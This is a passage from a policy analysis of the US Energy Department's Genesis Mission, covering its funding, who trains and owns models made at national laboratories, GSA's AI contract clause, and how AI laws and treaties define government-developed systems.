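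Neither company announced that it would hand over more weights, let a laboratory retrain its model, or train a new model with laboratory staff. The tools Anthropic proposed would not change Claude's weights.

Both companies expected to learn from the laboratories. More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories had tested frontier models on problems from their own fields in an event with OpenAI, and their feedback was meant to inform future systems. Anthropic also planned to use what it learned to improve its tools. Laboratory staff may therefore influence a company's next model without training it. This is a real contribution, but companies get similar help from many of their customers, and few people would call those customers developers.

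In February 2026 DOE created the Genesis Mission Consortium to bring these partners together. It has working groups on AI models, data, computing and robotics, and the contractor TechWerx administers it, according to DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). By July it had 41 companies, non-profit bodies and philanthropic organisations as members, alongside the laboratories and five NNSA plants and sites. Gil put the number of participating organisations at around 70 in November.

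According to the think tank IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, DOE expects companies that join the mission to contribute computing power, AI tokens (free use of their models, which is normally billed by the token), expertise or other support. In return, they get access to DOE's data, experts and facilities. Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, writes that the companies are contributing in the hope of future revenue rather than winning contracts to provide services.

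IFP warned that the mission should give federally funded scientists the use of private resources and expertise, "rather than simply giving funds, data, or scientific expertise to industry". What each side gives the other also matters for deciding who developed a model. If a company uses what it learns from a laboratory's data to train a model at its own offices, the government will have supplied an important input to a product that the company builds, holds and sells.

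### The research teams

DOE's largest competition under the mission offered $293 million to teams working on the national challenges. In July 2026 it selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to deliver nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. Selection only started negotiations, and DOE could still withdraw before paying anything.

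Companies take part in far more projects than they lead. The 278 teams include 157 companies, more than any other kind of institution, partly because DOE required the larger teams to have a private partner.

On 8 October DOE added 12 larger awards, worth $159 million, and six smaller ones. One project, led by the University of California San Diego, will greatly expand a database of RNA structures for training AI models. Another, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, will build a shared AI platform for designing and running particle accelerators, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

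A model from the Genesis Mission could therefore be the work of a university, a laboratory, a company or all three. Federal money alone would be weak evidence that the government developed it, as the Supreme Court's diabetes records case suggests.

### Adding up the money

Officials and journalists have given very different totals for the mission, mostly because they were counting different things.

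| Amount | Announced | Who provides it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $320 million | December 2025 | DOE | Awards for the platform, AI models, data and robotics |
| $293 million | March 2026 | DOE | Competition for research teams |
| Over $5 billion | July 2026 | More than 15 federal agencies | Research funding, datasets and facilities |
| $2.4 billion | October 2026 | 11 technology partners | AI tools and computing credits |
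| Up to $467.8 million | November 2026 | Congress, if it agrees | Draft appropriations for DOE |

The first two rows are separate sums of federal money, totaling about $613 million. The $159 million from October is probably part of the $293 million competition, so adding it would count the same money twice.

The $5 billion is much less definite. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes it as commitments by many agencies, which will contribute scientific datasets and research facilities as well as awards. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) identified about $2 billion. The National Science Foundation announced over $400 million for test beds and $100 million for datasets. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and more than $1.3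 billion in the next, so well over half of the $2 billion was planned for a year that had not yet begun.

Company pledges are mostly in kind. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced over $800 million from consortium members, including some direct funding. Wilkinson reported in October that Nvidia had promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, which leaves about $700 million of the roughly $2.4 billion total for the other eight partners. The two totals must overlap substantially, because *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) put all industry commitments at only $2.5 billion in late November.

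Credits are also hard to compare with cash. A laboratory with $10 million in credits can use that much of a company's service at the company's price, but the service may cost the company much less to provide, and the laboratory can't use the credits to hire a physicist.

Most credits for model use leave the weights with the company. But a laboratory could use computing credits to train its own model in a company's data centre. The company would then only host the model, much as Los Alamos hosts OpenAI's o3.

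Congress has been reluctant to add money. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new DOE office of AI and quantum technology, but both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee's draft in November would allow roughly $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. When Wilkinson reported on 23 November, Congress had not passed a budget for the year, and DOE was operating at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

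### Whether other research is paying for it

Many scientists feared that the mission would take money from other fields. Cho, writing for *Science* in late 2025, reported worries that DOE would create new offices by carving up its Office of Science, the largest US funder of the physical sciences. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one longtime observer told him. At a congressional hearing that December, Representative Deborah Ross welcomed the mission but warned that cuts elsewhere in DOE would harm it. The administration had proposed a 7% cut to the Office of Science and had terminated billions of dollars in grants.

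Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). He has also consistently argued for new money. He told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not reach its intended scale unless Congress made it "their own".

IFP found that most of the money for the $320 million awards and the later competition came from DOE's regular annual appropriations, often for work that the Office of Science was already funding, or from funds that laboratories set aside for their own research. Some also came from a July 2025 budget law, which gave DOE $150 million for scientific AI and the NNSA $115 million. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that some of the December awards had first opened to applicants in 2024, before the mission existed.

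This evidence fits both accounts. DOE may have put the Genesis name on an AI project it would have funded anyway, in which case no other field lost money, or it may have shrunk a physics programme to pay for the project, in which case the critics are right. Only a comparison of individual programme budgets before and after the order could settle the dispute. But Congress's refusal of the $1.2 billion gives DOE more reason to divert money from other programmes, because the mission's goals are growing and it has little new funding.

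### Models that laboratory staff train

Argonne's AuroraGPT project is the most direct attempt by a national laboratory to build its own language model. The project uses Aurora, Argonne's supercomputer, to train models for scientific work. A model that laboratory staff trained from scratch would be the laboratory's work in almost every sense, although Argonne's staff, like those at Los Alamos, work for a contractor.

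Argonne also received $30 million of the December 2025 awards for the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon). The consortium is meant to build "self-improving" models that draw on DOE's data and facilities, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). Four laboratories received $40 million for a companion project, the American Science Cloud, to store and distribute models and data.

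The $30 million ModCon award is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it can cost to develop a leading commercial system. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because a company would have to include the cost of its machines, while DOE already owns supercomputers. Even so, the award looks more suitable for specialised models than for a rival to GPT-6.2 or Claude.

DOE's plans point the same way. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, describes experts from all 17 laboratories working on three kinds of product:

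- frontier reasoning models that DOE and the NNSA have "tuned"
- scientific foundation models and faster substitutes for simulations, trained on DOE's experiments and simulations
- agents "built atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry".

Laboratories would have the strongest claim to having developed the scientific models, especially any they train from scratch. The tuned models would start from someone else's weights, and the agents would run on a company's model. The fact sheet doesn't list individual models or give sizes, training data or computing budgets, so it is better evidence of DOE's plans than of what it has built.

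The laboratories have trained smaller models, including the ArtIMis scientific models at Los Alamos and the neural network in the MADA fusion system. A network like MADA's can save a scientist days of waiting for simulations, though it cannot generate text.

Training a language model from scratch takes much more computation, but a laboratory can still do it on a modest scale. Suppose that staff train a model with 7 billion parameters, a common size in research, on 2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes

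6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations.

The run would last about six hours on the machine assumed in the earlier estimates, which sustains 4 × 10^18 operations per second. It would use less than a thousandth of the computation in a training run of 10^26 operations. Continued pretraining of Prospero, the Los Alamos and NVIDIA fusion model, used even less, about one part in 20,000 of such a run, but Prospero started from Llama, which took much more effort to develop.

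DOE is acquiring more machines that could narrow the gap. Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) list Lux, a partnership with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice, both partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia. A machine ten times as fast as the one in the estimate could complete a 10^26 run in about a month if it did nothing else. But laboratories promise their supercomputers to many users, and few laboratories would stop everyone else's work for a month to train a single model. Companies are also spending far more than DOE. IFP put industry's investment in new data centres at over $100 billion and questioned whether DOE should try to lead in this area alone.

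A treaty on frontier AI would probably cover only the most capable general-purpose models, so a small network that predicts fusion results would fall outside it no matter who trained it. The models that laboratories most clearly developed are therefore the least likely to need an exemption, at least until a laboratory trains a much larger one.

### Genesis-Science-1

In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched an initiative to create open-weight models for science. The first, Genesis-Science-1, will be the department's first large language model under the Genesis Mission. The department is developing it with Arcee AI, a small American company that builds open-weight models from start to finish.

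The Department of Energy wants open weights because a laboratory may need to run a model on its own machines, keep the same version for years or adapt it to a narrow field, as the department's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains. A company's online service may allow none of these.

The model will learn by working on reconstructed research jobs. One job might give it an old program in Fortran (a programming language from the 1950s), a half-finished set of simulations and conflicting run logs. It would have to decide which results to trust and what to try next, recover when a tool fails, and leave a record that another scientist could check. Experts will judge whether its conclusions are sound.

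Laboratories, universities and companies can all contribute to the training. For the early stages, DOE asked for scientific text, code and documentation. For later training, it asked for worked examples, practice tasks and tests that score the model's attempts. According to the Department of Energy (2026), DOE governs the review process, in which reviewers check each offer for scientific value, legal rights and technical fit, among other things. Successful applicants in the first round had until 28 August to deliver material for the early stages and until 14 September for the later ones. Further rounds were expected every three months.

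This makes it hard to name a single developer. Arcee has trained large models, including one with 400 billion parameters, only some of which are active for each token, and it will work with DOE scientists throughout. But the laboratories can supply much of the specialised material and help decide what counts as a good answer. In reinforcement learning, whoever writes the tasks and scoring rules strongly influences what the model learns, even if somebody else runs the computers.

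A DOE newsletter after the July summit described the model as still "being developed". DOE's announcements don't give the model's size or name the machine that will train it, but they invite outside organisations to offer extra training capacity. DOE plans to release the weights with a technical report and has promised to credit contributors in it, so the report could clarify much of who did what.

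### Who does the training

The projects so far fit three arrangements.

| Who trains the model | Documented examples | Main doubt about who developed it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | ArtIMis models; the small network in MADA | Whether contractor staff count as the government |
| A company, on a laboratory's machine | Apparently none for a frontier model | Whether supplying the machine counts as development |
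| A company and a laboratory together | Prospero; Genesis-Science-1, still in development | How to divide the credit |

If laboratory staff choose the data, write the training code and run the machine, the laboratory developed the model. No company would have a competing claim to be the developer, but an exemption for government-developed models might still not cover the model because of the courts' doubts about contractors.

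A company that trained its own model on a laboratory's supercomputer would be in almost the opposite position. The government might own the machine and pay for the electricity, but the company would make the decisions that determined what the model could do. The order allows this through user facility partnerships. The new machines DOE is building with AMD, Oracle and Nvidia could make it more common, depending on who gets to use them. An exemption based on where training took place would reward companies for renting government computers.

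Joint training is harder to classify. Los Alamos and NVIDIA built Prospero by retraining an existing model, so together they developed only part of it. The partners on Genesis-Science-1 may develop more of that model, but DOE has not said whether Arcee will start from scratch or from one of its earlier models. If Arcee starts from an earlier model, most of the new model's general ability may come from work Arcee did before DOE was involved.

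A clause that required a government to be the sole developer would exclude both models. If the clause also covered models that a government co-developed, it might include both, along with any company model to which a laboratory had contributed modestly.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

Supporters of the Genesis Mission often compare it with the Manhattan Project, and the order describes it as similarly urgent and ambitious. But the two differ in who builds the central technology. In the 1940s no company had an atomic bomb to sell. The government decided to make one, scientists at Los Alamos designed it, and contractors such as DuPont, which built the reactors at Hanford, worked at the government's direction. Private firms did much of the building, but the government was the only customer and owned the result.

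Companies built the frontier models used in the Genesis Mission before the government asked for them, largely with private money and for customers around the world. DOE's agents depend on those models. IFP concluded that industry has also led in scientific AI models, and advised DOE to consider carefully what any new model of its own would add.

Gil would probably object that this puts the model at the centre, where the data should be. He told Congress in December 2025 that "the data is the heart of the equation", and that good scientific datasets would take AI beyond language and code into physics, chemistry and engineering. The laboratories hold data that no company could collect, including the results of past nuclear tests. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is reasonable for a scientific model trained from scratch on those data, but not for an agent that sends its questions to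 Claude or GPT-6.2, because the company could withdraw the government's access to the most important component.

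## Who owns a model made or changed at a laboratory

An exemption for government-owned models would avoid many of the difficulties with the word "develops", because a lawyer could identify the owner from the contract without counting training operations or testing what a laboratory had added. But several parties can each own part of the same model, and models trained in the same way can have different owners under different contracts.

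### What there is to own

Owning a copy of a model, meaning the file on a particular machine, gives no right to make more copies, just as buying a novel gives no right to print it. The government could therefore own the drives that hold o3 at Los Alamos while OpenAI kept every right to reproduce or sell the model.

Copyright gives its owner control over copying, adapting and distributing a work, but it may not protect a model's weights. American copyright protects human authorship, and an algorithm sets the weights without anyone choosing the individual numbers. A company could reply that its engineers made creative choices about the training data and the design of the network. It could not rely on the cost of training, because the US Supreme Court held in 1991 that hard work without some creativity does not earn a copyright, and denied protection to an ordinary telephone directory. American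 courts do not appear to have settled whether copyright protects weights.

Anything that federal employees write as part of their duties has no copyright in the United States. If the federal staff of the National Energy Technology Laboratory trained a model, neither they nor DOE could claim copyright in it. The contractor that runs Los Alamos might be able to claim copyright in a model its employees trained.

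Trade secret law suits closed models better. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can keep this protection when it gives its weights to a laboratory under a confidentiality agreement, but loses it by publishing them. An altered model may contain secrets from both the company and the laboratory.

Patents cover inventions, such as a new training method, and are unlikely to cover a model's weights, which are a list of numbers. Patents are even less useful in weapons work, because the Atomic Energy Act forbids them on inventions useful only in an atomic weapon.

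A party that owns none of these things may still have a licence to use them. A permanent licence to run, alter and share a model is worth nearly as much as owning it, while a one-year licence to run it may be worth little after the year ends.

### The management contract

The contracts for running the laboratories take their standard clauses from the Department of Energy's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. For laboratories with a mission to pass technology to industry, the main data clause is the department's *Rights in data-technology transfer* (2018), which gives the government ownership of the technical data and software that the contractor first produces under the contract. The department's *Rights in data-facilities* (2017) allocates ownership similarly at sites without that mission.

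The technology transfer clause, which dates from 2000 and does not mention model weights, distinguishes software from computer databases. Software consists mainly of instructions, while a database is a collection of data that a computer can store, process and operate on. A file of weights fits the database definition fairly well, but the classification makes little difference to title because new material of either type belongs to the government.

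The contractor may ask DOE for permission to claim copyright in work it has produced. If DOE agrees, the contractor can license the work commercially, while the government keeps a free and irrevocable licence to copy, adapt and use it. For an initial period, normally five years, the government cannot distribute the work to the public under that licence. After that, it can do so and authorise others to do the same. The government could therefore own a model's file while the contractor owns any copyright in the model.

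A separate clause, 970.5204-3, gives the government ownership of almost all records that the contractor acquires or generates in doing the work. For a training run, these would normally include the logs, test results and notes on the choice of data. The contractor keeps a few categories, such as personnel files, its own legal advice and the licences it has granted. The rest are federal property from the start, unlike the data in the diabetes case. DOE's rules let the public request them even while the contractor holds them, though DOE can refuse if they are classified or otherwise exempt.

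Under the separate rules for inventions, laboratory contractors can often take title to what their staff invent, subject to a government licence. Congress made an exception for sites devoted mainly to nuclear weapons or naval reactors, where DOE may keep title to inventions from those programmes.

These clauses give title to the United States, so whether a contractor is part of the government hardly affects ownership. A model that Triad's staff trained from scratch at Los Alamos with DOE money would normally be federal property, even if a court held that Triad, not the government, had developed it.

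### Agreements with outside partners

Under a CRADA, the contract for joint research, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and computing time but cannot pay the company. Each side can normally own what its employees invent, and the company must have the option of an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, to inventions by laboratory staff. Whichever side owns an invention, the government normally gets a free, irrevocable licence to use it or have others use it on the government's behalf.

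DOE may withhold a project's results from the public for up to five years if they would have been a trade secret had the company supplied them. The government can still use the results during that time. Material that the company brings to the project, such as its original weights, stays confidential for as long as it remains a trade secret. Because AI changes quickly, five years of protection could easily outlast the commercial value of whatever a laboratory added.

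When an outside sponsor pays the full cost of laboratory work, DOE calls it a Strategic Partnership Project. A private sponsor can usually take title to inventions and treat the data as its own confidential property, even though laboratory staff did the work. If the sponsor is another federal agency, the management contract's rules generally apply and the results go to the government. The same team could therefore train similar models for a company and for the Pentagon, and the company could own its model while the government owned the other.

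User agreements cover outsiders who bring their own project to a laboratory's machine. A non-proprietary user normally pays nothing for the machine but must publish the results, and the government gets broad rights in the data. A proprietary user pays the full cost and can keep the results private. It must remove its data before the agreement ends, because DOE's standard terms have typically given the government unlimited rights in anything left behind. A company that trained a model on a DOE supercomputer and did not delete its saved copies of the model could, in principle, give the government the right to publish them.

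A laboratory can also buy a commercial licence, as it does for ordinary software. The company still owns the model, and the laboratory can use it as the licence allows. The licence may forbid fine-tuning, or permit it and state who owns the result. If it permits fine-tuning without mentioning ownership, the parties have to rely on copyright and trade secret law, and it is uncertain whether copyright covers weights at all.

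### One set of weights under three contracts

Suppose laboratory staff fine-tune a company's closed model on 10,000 unclassified reports about corrosion, once under each contract. They use the same reports, settings and machine each time, and the resulting weights are identical.

Under a commercial licence, the company might allow the training but claim ownership of every modified version. The laboratory could then run the altered weights only until the licence expired. But the staff who did the training also work under the management contract, which already gives new data to the government. The contractor cannot give the company what belongs to DOE, so it would need DOE's consent to the company's terms.

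Under a CRADA, the company keeps its original weights, and the contractor can normally claim what its staff added. The two might agree that only the company may sell the improved model. The government could still use the additions for its own purposes, and DOE could withhold them from competitors for up to five years.

In the third case, DOE funds the work as an ordinary laboratory project, using a model whose licence permits changes and gives the licensor no rights to them. The changes then belong to the government, which may pass them to other laboratories or publish them, unless it has allowed the contractor to claim copyright.

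| Contract | Who owns the additions | What the government may do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial licence that claims modified versions | The company, if DOE has consented | Use them until the licence expires |
| CRADA | Normally the contractor, whose staff made them | Use them permanently for government purposes |
| Management contract | The federal government | Use, alter, share or publish them |

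Even when training has changed every number in a model's file, anyone who has both versions can find what the laboratory added by subtracting the original weights from the altered ones. With low-rank adaptation, the additions are in a separate file from the start.

The difference file is useless without the company's weights. In the CRADA and management contract cases, the government has lasting rights in the additions but still needs permission to run the original model. If that permission ends, the government keeps its rights but can no longer use the additions. A careful negotiator would therefore ask for a licence to the original model that lasts as long as those rights, and a company would probably charge a lot for it.

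An exemption for models that a government "owns" would probably not cover a model made or changed under the commercial licence or the CRADA. Under the management contract, it would clearly cover the additions, but it would cover the working model only if the government owned enough of it to qualify. The answer would not depend on what the staff did at the machine in any of the three cases.

### The missing Genesis policy

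Section 5(c) of the Genesis order requires clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation for intellectual property developed under the mission. These must also cover discoveries from AI-directed experiments, where it may be hard to name a human inventor. As of early December 2026, DOE does not appear to have published these policies or the standard model-sharing agreements that the order also requires. It may have internal versions, but partners and outside researchers have no common rule they can look up.

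Existing contracts fill much of the gap. A laboratory's own Genesis project would normally come under its management contract. A university or company that receives a federal grant usually keeps title to what it produces, and the government gets a licence to use the work for federal purposes. A team that includes a laboratory, a university and a company has to combine these rules, and its members may have to negotiate who owns a jointly trained model.

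The companies' contributions make a common policy more valuable. Wilkinson described the mission's consortium as a place for "co-creation" but did not say how its members would share what they create. A company that lends a model to a laboratory for free may expect more in return than one that sells access at full price.

DOE plans to publish the weights of Genesis-Science-1, the model it is developing with Arcee AI. Publication would end any trade secret in the weights, and a permissive licence would let anyone run or alter them. Whether DOE or Arcee owned the model would then have little effect on who could use it, but would still determine whether an exemption based on ownership applied.

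### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts that other agencies can use, has been much more open about ownership than DOE. Under its March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the contractor would keep ownership of the base model, while the government would own its data and any "custom development", including a model that the contractor had fine-tuned specifically for the government.

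Under the draft, the company could use government data and custom developments only to perform the contract or for other purposes the contracting officer approved in writing. It could not train models for other customers on government data, and it would have to delete its copies of the data and the custom model when the contract ended.

Under this draft, the government's licence to use the company's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" would have lasted only as long as the contract. An agency could then have owned a fine-tuned model but no longer had permission to run its underlying weights, much as in the corrosion example.

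The draft also defined custom development very broadly. It included configurations and workflows as well as training, so instructions a contractor wrote for one agency might become federal property. It excluded the company's earlier inventions and anything the company developed independently. But engineers often learn general lessons from one customer's project, and they would have had to work out which of those lessons they could reuse.

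Nextgov's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks in GSA’s draft AI procurement* (2026) reported that industry groups objected to the draft, including to the government's ownership of custom developments. GSA published a revised draft in June. The law firm PilieroMazza found that the revision kept government ownership of custom developments but narrowed the licence to use the model. ACT (2026), a trade group for app developers, welcomed the clarity that companies would keep the intellectual property in their training data and models. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, also welcomed the protection for contractors' property but still wanted GSA to narrow the ownership terms. The software industry group BSA asked GSA to revise how the clause allocated ownership and licensing rights.

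### The version in force

GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to an agency's purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, though contracting officers could use it earlier and add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It remains in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule.

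The final clause applies when the government buys a product that handles government data and has a language model as an important feature. It generally does not apply when a contractor uses AI only internally. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes a wider definition of "background data", which now includes proprietary content and other intellectual property that predates the contract or was developed independently of it. GSA also removed such material from the definition of the AI's outputs. Both changes help a company show that the government never owned material the company brought to a project.

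The government gained protection for what Wiley and Will call "government usage context", which is information that is created by the government's use of the AI and reveals how the government works. For example, if an agency suddenly asked thousands of questions about one virus, the pattern could expose an investigation even if no single question did. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test and was "obviously thrilled" with the result.

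Will does not list government ownership of custom developments among the changes from the June draft, which is some evidence that the June terms were kept. But GSA rewrote so many definitions that the March wording is a poor guide to the clause now in force.

Much of the public argument was about political bias. The earlier drafts required contractors to follow a list of "unbiased AI principles", which GSA has mostly removed. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the final terms a "significant improvement" but thought an official could still use them to pressure a supplier. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but worried about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she said people could interpret differently. Will (2026)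 reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said parts of the clause could still deter technology companies from selling to the government.

Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." His objection applies equally to exemptions. The final clause moved in this direction by passing its duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. The principle works well for protecting data, because anyone who holds sensitive records can leak them, regardless of who trained the model. It would be less helpful for a treaty meant to limit dangerous abilities, since a model can be dangerous without ever handling government data.

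### Whether the clause reaches the laboratories

GSA's clause does not automatically apply to DOE's laboratories. GSA intended it for its own government-wide contracts, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted of the June draft. The laboratories' management contracts follow DOE's rules. A direct agreement between OpenAI and Los Alamos, or a CRADA with Anthropic, would not include the clause unless the parties added it.

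The GSA clause could still apply to some purchases. DOE can order products through GSA's contracts, and federal rules allow agencies to authorise certain contractors to do the same. If a laboratory obtained a chatbot this way, the order would probably include the clause. A scientist could then use one model under GSA's terms and another under a licence the laboratory negotiated itself.

Buyers can also avoid the clause. FedScoop (2026) reported that Menaka Kalaskar, who heads Palantir's US government legal and contracting team, said at a July hearing that agencies might have to look for contracts outside GSA if GSA kept the June wording. She meant this as a criticism, but it also shows that the ownership terms for the same product can depend on how an agency buys it. Even the March draft let the company and the agency agree to revise its ownership section at the time of an order.

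### Choosing the owner in advance

This freedom makes sense in ordinary commerce. A company that supplies a valuable model may insist on keeping it, and a laboratory that supplies secret data may refuse to let the results leave. The parties can then set a price based on who gets what.

If a rule's application depends on who owns a model, a company can avoid the rule by transferring title. Suppose a treaty limited the training of powerful models but exempted those that a government owned. A company could train a model at its own expense, assign title to DOE for one dollar, and take back a permanent, exclusive licence to sell access to it. The model would then be exempt, even though the government held only the title and the company kept the weights, the customers and the revenue.

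The test could also fail in the other direction, by counting a model as privately owned even though no private customer could ever use it. This would happen if a laboratory spent months training a company's model on weapons data and kept the only copy on a classified network, while the contract left title with the company.

An ownership test has two advantages over measuring what a laboratory added to a model. An owner can sell a model, delete it or sue someone who copies it, and few companies would give up those powers over their most valuable product just to escape a regulation. Contracts also leave dated documents that an inspector can read without seeing any secrets. But the contract that transfers title to the laboratory can also give the company an exclusive licence that returns nearly all of the owner's powers.

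A tribunal could reject the ownership label and examine the whole agreement, much as the US Supreme Court did when DOE's contractors amended their contracts to call themselves federal agents. It would then have to determine who trained the model, who can run it and who profits from it, so a treaty that exempted models by owner would not avoid those questions.

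## How exemption clauses define a government system

Laws and treaties rarely exempt something based on ownership alone. Exemptions in the AI rules that governments have adopted so far mostly depend on who carries out an activity, on whose behalf, or for what purpose. The law of the sea exempts government-owned ships, but only while they are doing government work. None of these texts has a special rule for a laboratory that the government owns and a contractor runs.

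### Work on a government's behalf

The first binding international treaty on AI covers contractors acting for governments. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Article 3 requires each country to apply the treaty to AI activities by "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". Countries must also address the risks from other private actors, but may choose how.

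This clause has almost the opposite effect of an exemption, because a state's own AI work is subject to the stricter duty. A government that wanted fewer duties would therefore have a reason to call its laboratories private, whereas an exemption based on ownership would give it a reason to call them governmental.

The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) leaves little room for the first of these arguments. Its definition of a public authority includes any body of public law at any level and any private person who exercises official powers. According to the report, the treaty also covers private actors working under a contract with a public authority. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but on this reading it would hardly matter whether Triad, the company that runs Los Alamos, is part of the government. It would only matter whether Triad did the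 AI work under its contract with DOE.

The treaty also applies to activities rather than to finished models. The explanatory report's examples of development include both building a model and "fine-tuning existing models for specific tasks". A company's original training and a laboratory's later fine-tuning can therefore count as separate activities, each with different people responsible, and nobody has to name a single developer. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, cautions that the way the treaty treats public and private actors reflects the setting in which states negotiated it, so its wording may not transfer easily to a treaty about dangerous capabilities.

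The United States signed the treaty but has not ratified it, so is not bound to apply it. The treaty comes into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. It had not met that threshold when the European Commission proposed in 2025 that the EU approve it. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces the Commission's draft decision.

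The White House budget office uses similar language for AI within the US government in two memoranda from April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. They cover AI developed, used or acquired "by or on behalf of" federal agencies. M-25-22 excludes AI that a contractor uses only incidentally while doing its job. A chatbot that a Los Alamos accountant chose to use to tidy a spreadsheet might fall under that exclusion, but a model that DOE had ordered would not.

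Both memoranda exclude national security systems. Under US law, these include systems that a contractor operates for an agency if the systems serve purposes such as intelligence or weapons work, or hold classified information. Ordinary AI work therefore stays under the budget office's rules when an agency hires a contractor to do it, and secret work stays outside them.

### Purpose, whoever does the work

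The Council of Europe treaty also has exemptions based on purpose. A country does not have to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and national defence is outside the treaty altogether. According to the explanatory report, the security exception applies regardless of the type of entity involved, so it can cover a company as well as a ministry.

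The drafters took the wording of the defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps defence out of everything the organisation does, so the reason for the exclusion has little to do with AI. The security exception is more flexible because a country may choose not to use it, and it covers only part of what a dual-use system does. If a laboratory used one model for both warhead design and battery research, the treaty could still apply to the battery research.

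A third exclusion covers research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters expected systems to comply in principle once they became available, including in how they had been designed and developed. At a laboratory, someone would have to decide when an experimental system counts as available for use. Scientists who ask a new model questions every day may be both testing it and relying on it.

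The exemption in the EU's AI Act depends even more heavily on purpose. Paragraph 3 of *Article 2* excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of entity that sells or uses them. *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, specifies that the entity may be public or private. It justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that defence policy is subject to international law.

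The exclusion applies to a system "with or without modification". An army that adopts a civilian product unchanged is treated the same as one that retrains it for a year, so nobody has to measure how much the army added. Under the recital, if somebody uses a system built for defence in civilian work, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

"Exclusively" is much stricter than "related to". A system with even one civilian use would not qualify as a whole for the European exemption, but its purely military uses might, because the clause applies "where and in so far" as the purpose is exclusive. The Act would seldom apply to an American weapons laboratory, but a treaty could use the same wording.

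This exclusion mentions AI systems but not AI models, which matters to anyone borrowing it because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A few paragraphs later, the exemption for products made solely for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models". One could infer that a company keeps its duties for a general-purpose model even when a defence ministry has built a secret system on it. The ministry would still have a good argument for exemption, because the paragraph containing the exclusion also preserves the member states' powers over national security.

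The European clause may also be less secure than it looks. Negotiators settled it late in their talks, according to the academic law site Verfassungsblog, and it is hard to reconcile with earlier decisions of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020 the court held that EU law applied when governments made telecommunications companies keep or hand over customers' data for national security reasons. Activities that a state's own agencies carried out directly could still fall outside EU law. The AI Act's clause depends on the purpose of an activity rather than, as in the court's approach, on who carries it out.

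If the court applied its older approach to AI, a ministry might be exempt when it trained a model itself but not when it required a company to do so. A contractor-run laboratory would fall awkwardly between these cases. Verfassungsblog also casts doubt on whether anyone can reliably separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers.

### Who counts as a person

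California and New York both place duties on a "frontier developer", which must be a "person" under a definition that New York copied from California. If a government is not a "person", a model it trains has no developer to whom those duties apply. This is probably the closest current AI law comes to exempting government-developed models, although neither statute describes it as an exemption.

New York's law is the more explicit of the two. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a definition of "person" that begins with individuals and companies and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The governor signed this amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

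New York's list includes limited liability companies, the legal form of many laboratory operators. One such operator, Brookhaven Science Associates, runs Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, and the act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. If Brookhaven trained a large enough model, the company could argue that it was doing the federal government's work. The state could answer that the operator is still a company, and that the definition depends on the type of organisation regardless of whom it works for.

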